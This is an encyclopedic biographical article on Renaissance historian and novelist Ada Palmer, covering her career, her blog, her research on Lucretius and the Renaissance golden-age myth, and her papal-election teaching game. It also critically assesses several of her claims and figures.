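# Ada Palmer: Renaissance historian, novelist and commentator on technology

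## Education, university posts and public writing

Ada Palmer is an American historian of Renaissance Europe and a science fiction novelist who teaches at the University of Chicago. She studies the history of ideas, especially radical and forbidden ideas such as heresy and atheism. Readers outside her field mostly know her for Terra Ignota, four novels set in the twenty-fifth century, or for *Inventing the Renaissance* (2025), a long popular history of the period and its legend. Since 2023 she has also commented publicly on artificial intelligence.

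Censorship links Palmer's study of fifteenth-century books to her commentary on technology. Rare Book School's profile *Ada Palmer* describes her current research as a study of how censorship changes during revolutions in information technology, from print to digital. People who wonder how AI will affect the spread of information often compare it to the printing press, whose effects Palmer knows as a historian. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists an essay for Microsoft's AI Anthology of May 2023, "We Are an Information Revolution Species", and a talk at Yale in December 2025 on democracy and a fair economy in the age of AI.

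### Training and posts

Palmer entered Simon's Rock, a small college in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, at fifteen and earned an associate degree there in 1999. She then earned a BA in history at Bryn Mawr College (2001) and an MA (2003) and a PhD (2009) at Harvard. Much of her training was in languages. She spent the summer of 2004 in Rome studying Latin with Reginald Foster, a priest famous for teaching it as a spoken language, and returned to Italy on a Fulbright grant in 2006–07.

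Texas A&M University hired her as an assistant professor in 2009. She stayed until 2014, apart from a fellowship year in 2011–12 at Villa I Tatti, Harvard's centre for Italian Renaissance studies in Florence. The University of Chicago then hired her as an assistant professor and promoted her in 2018 to associate professor, the rank below full professor, which she still holds. Her CV and the university's profile, *Ada Palmer*, both list her as an associate professor, though interviewers and publishers often call her "professor" as a courtesy. The American Council of Learned Societies gave her a fellowship for 2019–20. From 2018 to 2021 she also shared a grant from the Neubauer Collegium, a research institute at Chicago, for a project on censorship with the historian Adrian Johns and the novelist Cory Doctorow.

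Palmer has published fewer specialist works than popular ones, but the specialist works came first. She lists three articles in peer-reviewed journals, from 2012, 2017 and 2023, as well as several book chapters and a monograph on Renaissance readers of the Roman poet Lucretius. The *Journal of the History of Ideas* gave her its prize for the best article it published in 2012. Some of her best-known claims appear in essays and interviews, which are not peer reviewed.

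### Renaissance, humanist, reception

The Renaissance is the period of European history from roughly 1350 to 1600, named for the revival of ancient Greek and Roman learning. These dates are a convenience, since scholars in different fields choose different ones. Palmer told the economist Paul Krugman, in *Paul Krugman in Conversation with Ada Palmer* (2025), that her university's English department says the Renaissance gets going around 1550 and has Shakespeare at its core, while the Italianists say it starts with Dante, peaks by 1400 and is nearly over by 1500. The period appeals to her because medieval beliefs about science, religion and the world mixed with ancient ones, which scholars were piecing together from rediscovered books, and produced ideas that were in neither tradition.

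Those scholars were the humanists, who recovered, edited and taught ancient Greek and Latin texts. Palmer explained to Krugman that an *umanista* was a grammar teacher with a new kind of school curriculum. The word "humanist" misleads modern readers because it now suggests someone with a secular philosophy of life.

Reception, the third term, is how later readers understood, used and changed an older text. Palmer's example from the same conversation is the word *popolo* in Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine diplomat and political writer, who wanted the *popolo* to have a full share in government. Nineteenth-century readers took the word to mean "the people" and celebrated him as an early theorist of democracy. In Florence it meant the hereditary elite of the merchant guilds, about five per cent of the population, so his theory was one of oligarchy. A historian of reception wants to translate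 the word correctly, but is equally interested in who found the mistranslation useful and why.

### A historian in order to write novels

Palmer wrote in "Why All Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Are Historians", an essay for the magazine Strange Horizons in early 2026, that she had wanted to write science fiction and fantasy since early childhood and became a historian because it would be "the perfect training". In an interview a few weeks later, she told the writer Sam Matey that without history she would write more novels "and they would be less good".

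Palmer's historical approach slows her fiction writing. She told Matey that she spends at least five years building an imagined world before she writes in it. She starts by asking which features of present life did not exist in the same form 200 years ago, reasoning that whatever is new and unstable now will probably look different in another 200 years. She can list about fifteen, including the family, suburbs, the food supply and the idea that a country should coincide with a people, which she dates back only about 180 years. The method helps her identify what will probably change, but not what it will change into, so the same question can lead to different imagined futures. In Terra Ignota, people choose their nation regardless of where they live. She is also writing a novel with the science fiction writer Jo Walton about making a distant planet habitable, in which the political units are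 enlarged versions of today's European and African Unions.

She has given another reason, which comes from the books she reads at work. Palmer (2016) argued in *Terra Ignota* that before industrial printing, an author could not count on an audience of contemporaries. Copies were slow to make and even slower to travel, so ambitious writers addressed strangers in later centuries and answered strangers in earlier ones. They used imaginary lands, allegories and prophecies, which could still be understood in a changed world. She finds this closer to science fiction than to the modern realist novel, which is written for readers of its own decade. Her example is a chain of authors, each responding to the next: Voltaire, Francis Bacon, Petrarch, Boethius, Seneca and Plutarch. (The last link can't be right, as Plutarch was about twenty when Seneca died.) She wants her novels to be the next reply in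 the chain, which would make them works of reception themselves.

Palmer's fiction also shapes how she writes history. In *Inventing the Renaissance*, she delays revealing that Machiavelli's notes in his copy of Lucretius differed from everyone else's until readers know enough to be surprised. In Strange Horizons, she goes further and argues that writing history and writing fiction are the same craft. Historians collect facts, but they also argue about what causes societies to change. Novelists who invent worlds, she says, do the same whenever they decide how a world came to be as it is. A future that emerged from a third world war suggests that new ages begin in war, while one that grew out of slow reform makes peaceful change seem possible. Because she thinks most people learn how history works from such stories, she calls their authors "the most influential historians practicing today".

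This stretches the word "historian" a long way. Palmer says that historians test hypotheses, which novelists can't do because no document can turn up to prove an invented history wrong. She also cites no survey or sales figures for her claim about where people get their ideas of history, and school, television and family stories are other obvious sources. But it is hard to dispute the more modest claim that novelists spread ideas about how the world changes, whether or not they mean to, and that outdated ideas spread as easily as good ones. Palmer complains in the essay that one bestseller "can undo the labors of a thousand academic monographs", which helps explain her own popular writing.

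### ExUrbe and its readers

Most of that writing began on ExUrbe, the blog she has kept since 2011. The name is Latin for "from the city", and the early posts came out of her fellowship year in Florence. *Machiavelli I* (2012), the first part of her best-known series, opens with Palmer already homesick for Florence, missing the squash blossoms on pizza, the cathedral dome that always looked too big and the church bells that inexplicably rang at 6:12. She then turns to the question she most likes strangers to ask, which is why Machiavelli matters. She had read *The Prince* at school and remembered the line about being feared rather than loved, but she didn't know why he mattered and suspected that her teacher didn't either. After ten years as a specialist, she thought she could finally explain it. The series title, "S.P.Q.F.", adapts the Roman abbreviation for "the Senate and People of Rome"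 to Florence, and she presents Machiavelli as above all a patriot trying to keep a weak republic alive.

She lists "The Shape of Rome", from August 2013, among her favourite posts in her *Site Map*, along with a comparison of two television dramas about the Borgias, the family of Pope Alexander VI, in which she asks what accuracy in historical fiction should mean. She has also written a long series on the history of scepticism and a guide to finding good gelato anywhere in the world, which *The Economist* once featured.

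The tone is chatty and often silly. When Palmer announced that her Renaissance book had something for fantasy readers, she promised a well-sourced argument that Pope Paul II was a vampire, and asked who she was to doubt the period accounts. But she has a serious reason for putting herself on the page. Campbell (2026), in *Reinventing the Renaissance*, reviews *Inventing the Renaissance*, which grew out of the blog and reworks several of its series. He reports that Palmer rejects the invisible, all-knowing narrator of academic history because historians' temperaments and interests strongly influence what they study, and she would rather let readers see hers. Her candor helps readers allow for her enthusiasms and makes her very enjoyable to read, though the enjoyment isn't evidence that she is right.

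The blog found readers well outside Renaissance studies. Krugman, who won the Nobel prize for work on trade, thinks he first came across her there, and describes its subjects as history, philosophy and gelato. He later joined her in a discussion of social science and science fiction at the City University of New York. *The Future Finds Its Own Uses for Things* (Farrell, 2021) lists the other speakers as Walton, the economics writer Noah Smith and the political scientist Henry Farrell. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed her in 2023, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed her for a second time in 2026, about Machiavelli. Several of these hosts write about technology and the economy for large audiences, so her ideas about printing could reach people interested in AI.

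Palmer also composes music for unaccompanied voices, most of it for her group Sassafrass, including a stage play on Norse myth first performed in 2013. She has written about Japanese comics since 2008, especially those of Osamu Tezuka, and advises publishers of manga and anime. She has been a columnist for *Strange Horizons* since 2022, writing on subjects including disability, translation and anime. She and Walton make a podcast, *Ex Urbe, Ad Astra*.

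### Current projects

Palmer and Walton collaborated again on *Trace Elements: Conversations on the Project of Science Fiction and Fantasy*, a collection of essays they wrote together and separately. Palmer's CV forecast publication in February 2026, but Tor Books published it on 24 March, according to the publisher's NetGalley listing and the review in the Chicago Review of Books (2026). In the essays, they take up an argument about what science fiction is and what it is for, which fans began in the letter columns of 1920s pulp magazines. They cover subjects from Diderot to publishing history to the manga *Yu-Gi-Oh!*.

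Palmer's next novels draw on Norse myth, and her work as a historian informs them too. The first has changed title and publication date more than once. Older announcements list it as *Fire in the Dark*, the first book of the Hearthfire Saga, due in early 2027 or in July of that year. It is now called *And Loki in His Prison*, the first of two books in the series Hanged God's Game, and in *And Loki in His Prison* Palmer gives the publication date as 1 June 2027. In *Fire in the Dark*, she points out that fiction about myths usually follows the versions its author read as a child, which can be as much as seventy years behind the scholarship. She wants to bring recent research to readers who don't read academic journals.

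Palmer also thinks the Norse myths can help people imagine climate change. In them, the gods can be wounded and need human help to defend a fragile earth against ice, fire and storm. She told Matey that this is a better starting point than Christianity or Islam, which in her account treat the earth as disposable and leave its care to an all-powerful creator. That description of the two religions is too sweeping, though her case for the Norse myths doesn't depend on the contrast. In Genesis, God puts the first man in a garden to tend it, and many Muslims read the Qur'an as making human beings stewards of the earth.

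Palmer is writing a scholarly book, *Why We Censor: Motives of Information Control from Antiquity to the Internet*. She is also editing, with Thomas Noriega, a set of banned English comic plays from the seventeenth century.

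## Research on Lucretius and the myth of a golden age

Palmer's first major research project was on how Christian scholars read Lucretius's poem, which contradicted most of what they believed. In *Reading Lucretius in the Renaissance* (2014), she follows the poem from 1417, when the humanist Poggio Bracciolini found a copy in Germany, to 1600.

In *De rerum natura* (*On the Nature of Things*), the Roman poet Lucretius put the philosophy of the Greek thinker Epicurus into verse around the middle of the first century BC. The poem has six books and more than 7,000 lines. According to Lucretius, everything consists of atoms moving through empty space. They collide, join to form stars, animals and people, and eventually separate. He explains free will by saying that atoms sometimes swerve unpredictably. In his view, gods exist, but they didn't design the world for human beings, don't run it and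 don't hear prayers. He also argues that the soul dies with the body, so nobody need fear punishment after death.

In an interview for Good Authority, a political science website, Palmer said that Lucretius left the oldest surviving system that would still work without the gods. She doesn't call him an atheist, since he believed in gods. A medieval doubter asked how the moon moved, or how to tell good choices from bad ones, could only admit that he had no idea. A reader of Lucretius could point to a complete set of answers, and even if he thought them wrong, he could hope to come up with better ones.

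### Why Christians copied the poem

The humanists mainly wanted Lucretius's poem for its Latin. Cicero, Ovid and Quintilian had all praised him, and the humanists were trying to rid Latin of everything it had picked up since antiquity. That meant giving up the large technical vocabulary that medieval theologians such as Thomas Aquinas had built up for discussing perception, existence and the cosmos, so they needed classical replacements.

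Palmer (2023), in *Pomponio Leto's Lucretius, the Quest for a Classical Technical Lexicon*, examines the notes one of them made in his copy. Leto was a professor in Rome whose academy Pope Paul II shut down on charges of paganism and conspiracy. He went through the poem several times in different inks, and most of his notes are about grammar and vocabulary. He or a student then began an index to them, which has 235 entries for the first 67 leaves, almost all of them unusual words. Where Lucretius says that the gods need nothing from us, Leto only suggested where a Latin term for local gods might have come from. But he wrote "error" beside the denial that the world was made for humankind. Beside the attack on the immortal soul he wrote *opinio non christiana*, "not a Christian opinion", which his students copied into three other manuscripts.

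Humanists also found ways to make Lucretius respectable. Nicholas Hardy, who reviewed Palmer's book for *History of Intellectual Culture*, highlights several that she found. Some readers believed that the poem had originally had twenty-one books, so that atomism took up only a small part of it. Others thought that Lucretius had died too young to outgrow Epicurus's philosophy, or that Cicero had practically been his co-author. Many assumed that the wisest pagans had gone as far as reason could take them and would have got further with the Bible.

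### Counting notes in the margins

Leto might have been unusual, so Palmer looked at as many copies as she could. Golus (2018), in *Renaissance Woman*, a profile for a University of Chicago magazine, puts the total at 52 manuscripts and 172 printed copies, in libraries from Berlin to the Vatican. *Machiavelli and the Problems of Military Force* gives the number of manuscripts as 54. Palmer recorded which passages readers had marked and how, then compared the copies to see which habits were common. Most readers in the 1400s and 1500s marked difficult vocabulary, lines that resembled other classical poets, and famous people and places. They also liked the moral advice and the sex scene. In almost all the early copies, the passages in Book II that detail atomic physics have few or no notes.

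Niccolò Machiavelli copied out the whole poem himself, and his notes cluster in those passages. In one note, according to *Machiavelli and the Problems of Military Force*, he links the swerve of the atoms to free will. Palmer told Good Authority that three other copies, all owned by interesting humanists, also have notes there, but she considers the strength of Machiavelli's interest unique. In 2014 she wrote that his being exceptional "should surprise no one", but in the later *Inventing the Renaissance* she holds it back as a surprise.

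Fear doesn't explain very well why so many readers left the margins beside the passages on atoms blank. Some may have been fascinated by the atoms but too frightened to write anything down, especially as other people might see the book. Palmer told her students that shops near universities rented books out and encouraged customers to annotate them, because notes made a copy more valuable to the next reader. But a nervous Catholic could always write "error", as Leto did, and most didn't. Notes on the atoms also became much more common in the last decades of the 1500s, after the Church had published its first Index of prohibited books in 1559, when fear should have made them rarer.

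The evidence from manuscripts is stronger than that from print, because Palmer saw nearly all the surviving manuscripts but only 172 printed copies, well under one per cent of the roughly 30,000 that printers had sold by 1600. Hardy thinks she handles her numbers with due caution and praises her for combining them with close studies of individual readers. He calls her survey by far the most thorough for Lucretius, and the book one of the best introductions to the subject.

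Hardy also complains that Palmer gives slightly less attention to Lucretius's politics and to Book V, and less still to the form of his verse. He thinks she would have found more creative responses to the poem if she had spent more time on the poets who imitated it, since readers' notes may not show them. He also lists some slips in Latin, including one in her translation of Machiavelli's notes. Palmer has Machiavelli write that nothing is denser or thinner "by its fundamental nature", but Hardy thinks Machiavelli meant "than its original nature". The difference affects how Machiavelli understood the physics, but not which passages he annotated.

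Palmer is more speculative about what Machiavelli took from the poem. She compares his ethics to life in a closed terrarium. There may be enormous beings outside, but they never lift the lid, so the creatures inside can judge actions by what helps or harms their own community. She thinks Lucretius showed Machiavelli that such a system was possible, but adds that this needn't make Machiavelli an atheist. Her guess is reasonable, though the notes can only show what caught his attention. She also calls Machiavelli the founder of utilitarian ethics, a title philosophers usually give to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote more than 250 years later.

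### The disagreement with *The Swerve*

Many more people know the story of Poggio's discovery from Stephen Greenblatt's *The Swerve: How the World Became Modern* (2011), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Greenblatt, a Shakespeare scholar, presents the return of Lucretius as a turning point in Western culture. David Quint, who reviewed the book in *The New Republic*, took the "swerve" of the title to mean the Renaissance.

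Palmer discussed Greenblatt's *The Swerve* in "Lucretius after *The Swerve*", a 2017 review essay for the journal *Modern Philology*, together with *Lucretius and the Early Modern*, a collection of scholarly essays that she sees as partly a response to him. She agrees with Greenblatt that the poem eventually mattered enormously. Her survey gives reason to doubt that it mattered quickly, or that its first readers wanted what later readers found in it. The Latin word for the swerve, *clinamen*, occurs only once in the poem, and no Renaissance scholar had seen it before reading the poem. Leto's circle did notice the word and put it in the index, along with the words for "shattering the woods" and "turned to ashes".

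The order of events also counts against Greenblatt. Humanists had been hunting for lost books since the time of Petrarch, who died in 1374, so Poggio's find was a result of a Renaissance that had already begun. The historian John Monfasani (2012) complained that Greenblatt promises to explain how the Renaissance began but never does. Luke Slattery, in Antigone's *The Italian Job* (2023), goes further and says that nobody in the period fully and publicly defended either Lucretius or Epicurus. The closest example he finds is a private letter of 1429.

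Lorenzo Valla's dialogue *De voluptate* (*On Pleasure*), from the 1430s, is a possible exception. One of its speakers is an Epicurean, and Palmer calls the dialogue the most ambitious exploration of Epicureanism since antiquity. But the speaker's views aren't necessarily Valla's, and Valla had never read the poem by Lucretius that Poggio discovered. The manuscripts were in Florence, where Valla had too many enemies to get access to them, so he made up most of the philosophy himself, with some help from Cicero.

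Palmer studies the reception of Lucretius, though she told Golus that she prefers the term "transformation" because "reception" suggests that the thing received stays the same. Her next history book applies the idea to the Renaissance as a whole, examining what later ages did with the period and why.

### From a bad question to a long book

During the pandemic, journalists and others kept asking Palmer whether COVID would bring a golden age, reasoning that the Black Death had caused the Renaissance. In *There's no such thing as a 'golden age,' says Renaissance scholar*, she told UChicago News that this was "such a bad question" that she needed a blog post and then a book of more than 700 pages to answer it. She posted *Black Death, COVID, and Why We Keep Telling the Myth of a Renaissance Golden Age* on ExUrbe in June 2020 and warned readers that the full explanation was already approaching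 100,000 words. In the podcast episode *Renaissance Without the Myth with Ada Palmer*, she says she had expected publishers to want something short, but they asked for "a big fat tome". The book, *Inventing the Renaissance*, came out in 2025.

In the post, she first separates two meanings of "golden age": a time whose art and ideas later people admire, and a time one would choose to live in. She thinks the Renaissance was golden in the first sense and dreadful in the second, and that the golden age myth depends on confusing the two.

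### Who invented the golden age

The myth's idea of a dark age came from Petrarch, the Tuscan poet and scholar. He lost most of his scholarly friends to the Black Death. Two survivors set out to visit him, and bandits killed one of them on the way. When he read that travellers had once crossed the Roman Empire in safety, he concluded that the centuries since Rome had been a time of shadow. He thought Italy badly needed a golden age, but he didn't think one had begun.

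Leonardo Bruni, chancellor of Florence, completed the myth in his history of the Florentine people by dividing the past into ancient, middle and modern periods, which allowed the new age to be a glorious one. The name came later, from Giorgio Vasari's *rinascita* in 1550 and Jules Michelet's *renaissance* in 1855. Palmer attributes the myth's success to the need for legitimacy, meaning whatever persuades people that a government is real and has a right to rule. Many Italian rulers had seized power recently and violently, and a new golden age made a better story than how they had come to power.

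Her best example is Florence's war with Milan, which Florence didn't win. Gian Galeazzo Visconti, duke of Milan, won a major battle in 1402 but then died of a fever, and his troops went home. Bruni credited the outcome to Florentine cunning. When his history reached Milan, Duke Filippo Maria Visconti (Gian Galeazzo's son, though Palmer calls him the grandson) hired a humanist to write Milan's version. Other courts soon wanted their own histories, and all of them credited the patron with recently ending a bad middle age.

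Later governments and movements found the Renaissance just as useful. In the 1860s the Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt argued that it had produced modern, self-aware individuals. Palmer thinks this did lasting harm because it started a search for the one ingredient, which she calls the X-Factor, that turned medieval people into modern ones. Anyone who could name the ingredient could claim to be the heir of the Renaissance. Supporters of capitalism could point to banking, and Italian nationalists to national unity. Scholars have also proposed secular thought and republican government. One reader, Franklin Cox, replied under the post that Burckhardt himself portrays the Renaissance as dark and full of battles and murders. He has a point, but it doesn't answer Palmer's main charge, which is that Burckhardt made the period the birthplace of modernity.

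### Why life got worse

Palmer blames much of the misery on what people usually call progress. Governments got better at raising money, so they could afford larger armies, and better metallurgy and chemistry made the armies deadlier. Trade spread disease, and growing cities packed people together. Rich families could hire enough armed men to overpower a small state, and most Italian cities went through at least four violent regime changes in the 1400s. Plague kept returning after 1348. Palmer cites the economic historian Carlo Cipolla's finding that Florence had major outbreaks in 14 per cent of the years over the next two centuries, and Venice in 7 per cent.

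All of these trends and the art began in the Middle Ages, and Palmer thinks both intensified in the Renaissance. She argues that wealth and instability together produced the masterpieces, because insecure rulers spent heavily on palaces, libraries and epics to look legitimate. This explanation fits the upstart dukes of Milan better than Venice, which had Bellini and Titian even though it was the most stable of the large Italian states.

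Her evidence includes a fall in life expectancy at birth, from 35–40 years in thirteenth-century Italy to 18 in the Italian city-states by 1500. Palmer says that about 28 per cent of infants died in their first year in both periods, and that the difference comes mostly from children who survived infancy but died of new diseases before they were twelve. Among people who lived to twelve, she puts the average age at death at 54 in the 1200s and 45 to 48 in 1500, a drop of roughly an eighth, compared with about half for life expectancy at birth.

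These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 28 per cent of babies died in their first year and all the others lived to twelve and then died at 54 on average, life expectancy at birth would be about 39, so the upper figure of 40 is impossible. Even 35 would mean that only about one in nine of the children who survived infancy died before twelve, which is very few for a society without vaccines or clean water. A figure of 18 would mean that about half of them died before twelve. This is possible in a crowded city with frequent plague, but such a city would have needed a steady supply of newcomers to keep its population up.

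The comparison may also be uneven, because Palmer gives the earlier figure for "Italy" and the later one for city-states, and she notes that towns were deadlier than the countryside. She later says she is using figures for the big city-states, which may cover both dates, but she names no source for either average. Until someone can trace them, the drop from 35 to 18 is Palmer's estimate and not an established result. It is also weak support for blaming progress, because the Black Death fell between the two dates and plague alone could account for much of the change.

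Readers of the post argued about Palmer's statement that by the time you turned 18, half the children your age would be dead. The statement confuses an average with a median, though the mistake didn't affect the average itself. Palmer defended the sentence, then edited it, then deleted it after weeks of messages that she described as the kind of pile-on women who use statistics always face.

On COVID, Palmer answers that the Black Death brought change but did not guarantee a boom. Wages rose in some places, but in others they stayed flat or fell, or elites passed laws to hold workers down. She points to the Norse settlers in Greenland, whom the plague probably never reached. They depended on selling walrus ivory and skins to Europe. After 1348 the market collapsed and the ships stopped coming, and by about 1410 the settlers were gone.

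### Petrarch's plan and what came of it

Petrarch thought the remedy for his dark age was for Italy's future rulers to read the books that had formed Cicero and Seneca. He believed they would learn to put the public good before their families, as the Roman consul Brutus did when he executed his own sons for treason. Scholars went looking for these books, and princes hired humanists to teach their children.

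Italy's wars got worse after Petrarch wrote a poem begging Italians for peace. About 160 years later, in 1506, the commander of Florence's armies urged Machiavelli to keep writing his history of the times, fearing that later generations would otherwise never believe how quickly Italy had fallen into ruin. Palmer argues that Machiavelli saw that reading Cicero had failed to make rulers good. He still used the ancient books, but he treated history as a casebook, collecting examples of what had worked and what hadn't so that rulers could make better choices. Palmer calls this the birth of social science.

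The failure is less clear-cut than Palmer makes it sound, although Italy did not get the peace Petrarch had promised. A well-educated prince could still face a French invasion, and nobody knows how the same princes would have behaved without their tutors.

The books also had an effect that Petrarch never intended, which Palmer described to Good Authority using the example of Lucretius. Before 1480 the poem existed in a few dozen manuscripts, so full of copying errors that only expert Latinists could read them. Over the next century humanists, who cared about virtue and good Latin, corrected the text, added notes and vocabulary guides, and brought out thirty printed editions. By 1600 anyone with a decent education could find a readable copy in a good print shop. When the microscope, the telescope and the discovery that blood circulates then began to undermine Aristotle and Ptolemy, people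 who wanted a different account of nature could find one in Lucretius.

They had other sources besides Lucretius. Pierre Gassendi, the French priest who did most to make atoms acceptable to Christians in the seventeenth century, also worked closely on the life of Epicurus by the Greek writer Diogenes Laertius. But humanists had recovered and translated that book too, so his case supports Palmer's argument about unintended results.

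### Reviews and the Hugo Award

The most common doubt about *Inventing the Renaissance* is whether readers still need to be told that the golden age is a myth. Open Letters Review's *Inventing the Renaissance by Ada Palmer* treats the "golden age" as a straw man that readers of history have seen too often, for instance in Alexander Lee's *The Ugly Renaissance* (2014). This criticism is fair among specialists, and Palmer says many of her colleagues reject the old story, but the journalists who called her about COVID apparently still believed it.

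Adam Gopnik, in *The New Yorker*, found the book mostly compelling but thought that Palmer kept getting in the way of her own story, like someone taking selfies in front of the sights. He also called her "weirdly off base" on subjects such as the development of the visual arts, a more serious criticism of a book about the Renaissance. Epplett (2026), writing as a historian in *Book Review*, is warmer. She needed nearly twenty hours to read the book and found it dense and sometimes repetitive, but also entertaining. She would assign it to honours undergraduates as a textbook. She particularly likes how Palmer follows fifteen people through the period, so that the story changes depending on who is at its centre.

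In August 2026 the book won the Hugo Award for Best Related Work, according to the list of winners from LAcon, that year's World Science Fiction Convention. Members of the convention choose the Hugos, so the award is better evidence about Palmer's readership than about her demographic claims. In January of that year, Palmer had argued that the book belonged in the category, partly because fantasy writers so often borrow the pattern of a great past, a fall and a dark age.

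## Individual choice and historical forces in her teaching and novels

Palmer explores how much individuals can change history in both her best-known class and her novels. Historians call this power historical agency and weigh it against large forces such as economics, disease and technology. Petrarch's failed plan to bring Italy peace by educating its princes suggests that even very influential people seldom get the result they wanted, but Palmer thinks they still change what happens. She argues this in *On Progress and Historical Change* (2017), an essay she wrote for ExUrbe soon after the 2016 American presidential election, when many of her readers felt powerless.

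### Progress, great forces and individuals

Palmer begins with the word "progress", which historians distrust because of Whig history, which presents the past as a march towards liberal democracy. She complains that Whig historians sort people into heroes and villains and leave out anyone who is neither. The philosopher Marsilio Ficino wanted to use Platonic reason to heal the soul, so he has no place in a story about reason fighting faith. But Palmer still uses the word "progress" because she finds it hard to call the eradication of smallpox anything else.

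Palmer dates the idea of progress to Francis Bacon in the early seventeenth century. Lucretius had explained how inventions changed society in the past, but he didn't expect more change to come. Renaissance scholars hoped to regain the level of Rome and perhaps paint better than the Romans had. Bacon thought that people who studied nature together and shared what they found could make each generation's life slightly better than the last. He had no results to show yet, so he argued that a good God would not have given people the desire for a better world without the means to make one. In Palmer's account, science then took about two hundred years to do much for daily life. She separates Bacon from the ancients a little too sharply. Seneca predicted that later ages would discover much that was hidden from his own, although he was thinking of comets rather than practical improvements.

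Palmer then asks whether anyone controls this process. Economic and social historians often explain events by pressures too big for any individual to control, an approach she calls Great Forces history. Biographers and historians of ideas describe people who made a difference, such as Cesare Beccaria, who helped persuade European governments to give up torture. She rejects Thomas Carlyle's Victorian version of this, which treated humanity as raw material for a few great men. But she thinks good histories of great forces and of individuals are both true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Her main evidence is an election she runs for her students.

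### Electing a pope in Chicago

The papal election class began as a way to teach Machiavelli, who constantly refers to events his first readers had lived through without explaining them. Sustrik (2026) reports in *Ada Palmer: Inventing the Renaissance* that Palmer struggled with this for over a decade, changing the texts and adding class sessions. She solved the problem by having the students live through the run-up to the Italian Wars themselves.

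The election takes up part of her ten-week course on the Italian Renaissance. UChicago News reports in *Donning Renaissance costumes, students re-enact 1492 papal elections* that students first choose whether to play a moral or an immoral person. Each then opens a sealed envelope describing a historical figure's background, personality, goals, allies and enemies. The envelope also holds cards representing money, titles, armies, treasures, artists, and nieces and nephews available for marriage. A player might trade Leonardo da Vinci for three armies to defend a city against the French.

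Palmer makes the roles unequal on purpose. Some students play rich cardinals with a strong chance of becoming pope. Others play minor cardinals who have debts to settle, or who hope to win the throne three or four popes from now. The kings and queens of Europe sit in a locked basement room and smuggle orders to their agents by text message. Several characters have no vote, but they count the ballots, hand out the food, guard the door or direct the choir, so they can listen and pass on what they hear.

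The students arrive at class in character and keep bargaining between sessions. They meet in Rockefeller Chapel, the university's large neo-Gothic church, and wear costumes Palmer has collected. Cory Doctorow, her partner on the censorship project, says in *Against the great forces of history* that she keeps a Google Alert for theatre companies selling off old stock. In the version Palmer describes in her essay, a cardinal needs fourteen votes to win. The new pope and his inner circle then plan a war while the monarchs look for allies. After the armies fight, cardinals ask the pope to forgive their offences and condemn their enemies.

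The game has grown over the years. When Palmer answered readers' questions under her essay, it had up to 43 players and ran for four 90-minute sessions. Sustrik describes a three-week event with sixty students. Palmer lists nine runs alongside the Chicago course between 2015 and 2025. She has also offered it to outsiders. *Pope LARP report* (Levine, 2022) describes a three-day version for people attending that year's World Science Fiction Convention, with about 50 players and several dozen organisers and supporting characters.

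The university gave Palmer its Quantrell Award for excellence in undergraduate teaching in 2021. One student left the class "feeling like I'd had a religious experience", according to an evaluation quoted in Golus's University of Chicago Magazine profile of Palmer. Matey notes that the *New York Times* has also covered the class. *A Golden Age of Conclaves* (Swanson, 2025) reports what Palmer told the paper in May 2025, the week cardinals met in Rome to choose a successor to Pope Francis. She said that even the most powerful people can't control events well enough to get the outcome they want, and that the least powerful can still influence it if they work at it.

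### Similar popes, different wars

Palmer had run the election four times when she wrote her essay. The same few powerful cardinals were always the leading candidates. Usually a coalition formed around an outsider, who came very close, but one of the cardinals who started with a strong base usually won. The wars, though, were completely different each time. In one, France invaded Spain, and in another, France and Spain together invaded the Holy Roman Empire. One time the players agreed on a Europe-wide peace treaty, with marriages that looked likely to unite Europe's four great crowns until someone assassinated a crown prince.

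Palmer traces these differences to small acts, such as an insult, a bribe or the payment of someone else's debts. The winner never gets his fourteen votes from the same people, so he owes favours to a different group each time. In every election she has seen, at least one of the humble functionaries helped the winner by repeating a whisper at the right moment. Players' choices still matter after the vote. One year a Borgia won, and Palmer received a message after midnight about a secret meeting at nine the next morning in the economics café. The pope's armies took one of the conspirators' six cities, but he did not become master of Italy.

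She compares the situation to a dam that is about to break. Nobody can hold the water back, but everyone can dig a channel, and the channels determine where the flood goes and what it destroys. Keeping a fish tank taught her to expect side effects. A powder that corrected the water's acidity could also feed an algae bloom that used up the oxygen and suffocated the catfish. She thinks people slowly learn how such systems work and get better at changing them, so she believes in progress but does not think it inevitable. She would measure progress by things that people in almost any age would understand, such as how many infants die, or what share of a society's people can be murdered without anyone being punished.

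Doctorow draws a bolder lesson from the class than Palmer does. He says that four candidates emerge each year, two of them always the same and the other two different, and that human action determines the outcome. Palmer says that someone with a strong base usually wins, "perhaps inevitably". By her account, the students have much more influence over what the pope does than over what sort of man becomes pope.

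### What a classroom election can show

Palmer wrote the rules, which limits what she can learn from the results. She gave each figure the resources and goals she judged accurate, so the rich cardinals' repeated wins mostly confirm that the game works as she designed it. A war follows every election because the class includes one. Even the functionaries have influence only because she chose to include them. In Thompson's *Electing Alexander*, a chapter about another classroom game set at the same conclave, students play only the 23 cardinals who voted in 1492, so there are no clerks to influence the election.

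The variety isn't surprising either, since any bargaining game with dozens of players will rarely go the same way twice. Chicago undergraduates also have less to lose than a Renaissance cardinal did, and may be more willing to betray an ally or wreck a treaty for fun. Palmer moved some of the cardinals and disputes in time so that students who already know the history can't aim for the "correct" result. This frees them to pursue their characters' goals, but it also means the class can't test what might have happened in 1492.

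The class can show that historical forces and individual choice are compatible. Powerful families can be almost certain to win the papacy while a minor player's choice still decides which city burns. Finding out whether real events work this way requires historical documents, and Palmer says she sees the same pattern in them over and over.

Real conclaves give her some support. Swanson describes the election of 1458, when Cardinal d'Estouteville was backed by the French crown and had a royal fortune to distribute. He lost to the humanist Aeneas Piccolomini, though some of the story comes from Piccolomini's own memoirs, which may flatter him. In 1492, according to Palmer, Giuliano della Rovere brought 300,000 gold ducats from France and Genoa for bribes but lost to Rodrigo Borgia. The next year Borgia, a Valencian who was now Pope Alexander VI, granted Castile the lands Columbus had reached.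 An Italian pope with French backers might have been less generous to Castile, but Spanish ships would probably have kept crossing the Atlantic.

Students of such a history can't learn to predict it. A physicist can ignore the collisions of single molecules, but as Sustrik points out, a person in history is one of the molecules. Someone in Renaissance Italy would care whether Cardinal Ascanio Sforza was in the pope's inner circle, because that could determine whether an army sacked their city.

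### The world of Terra Ignota

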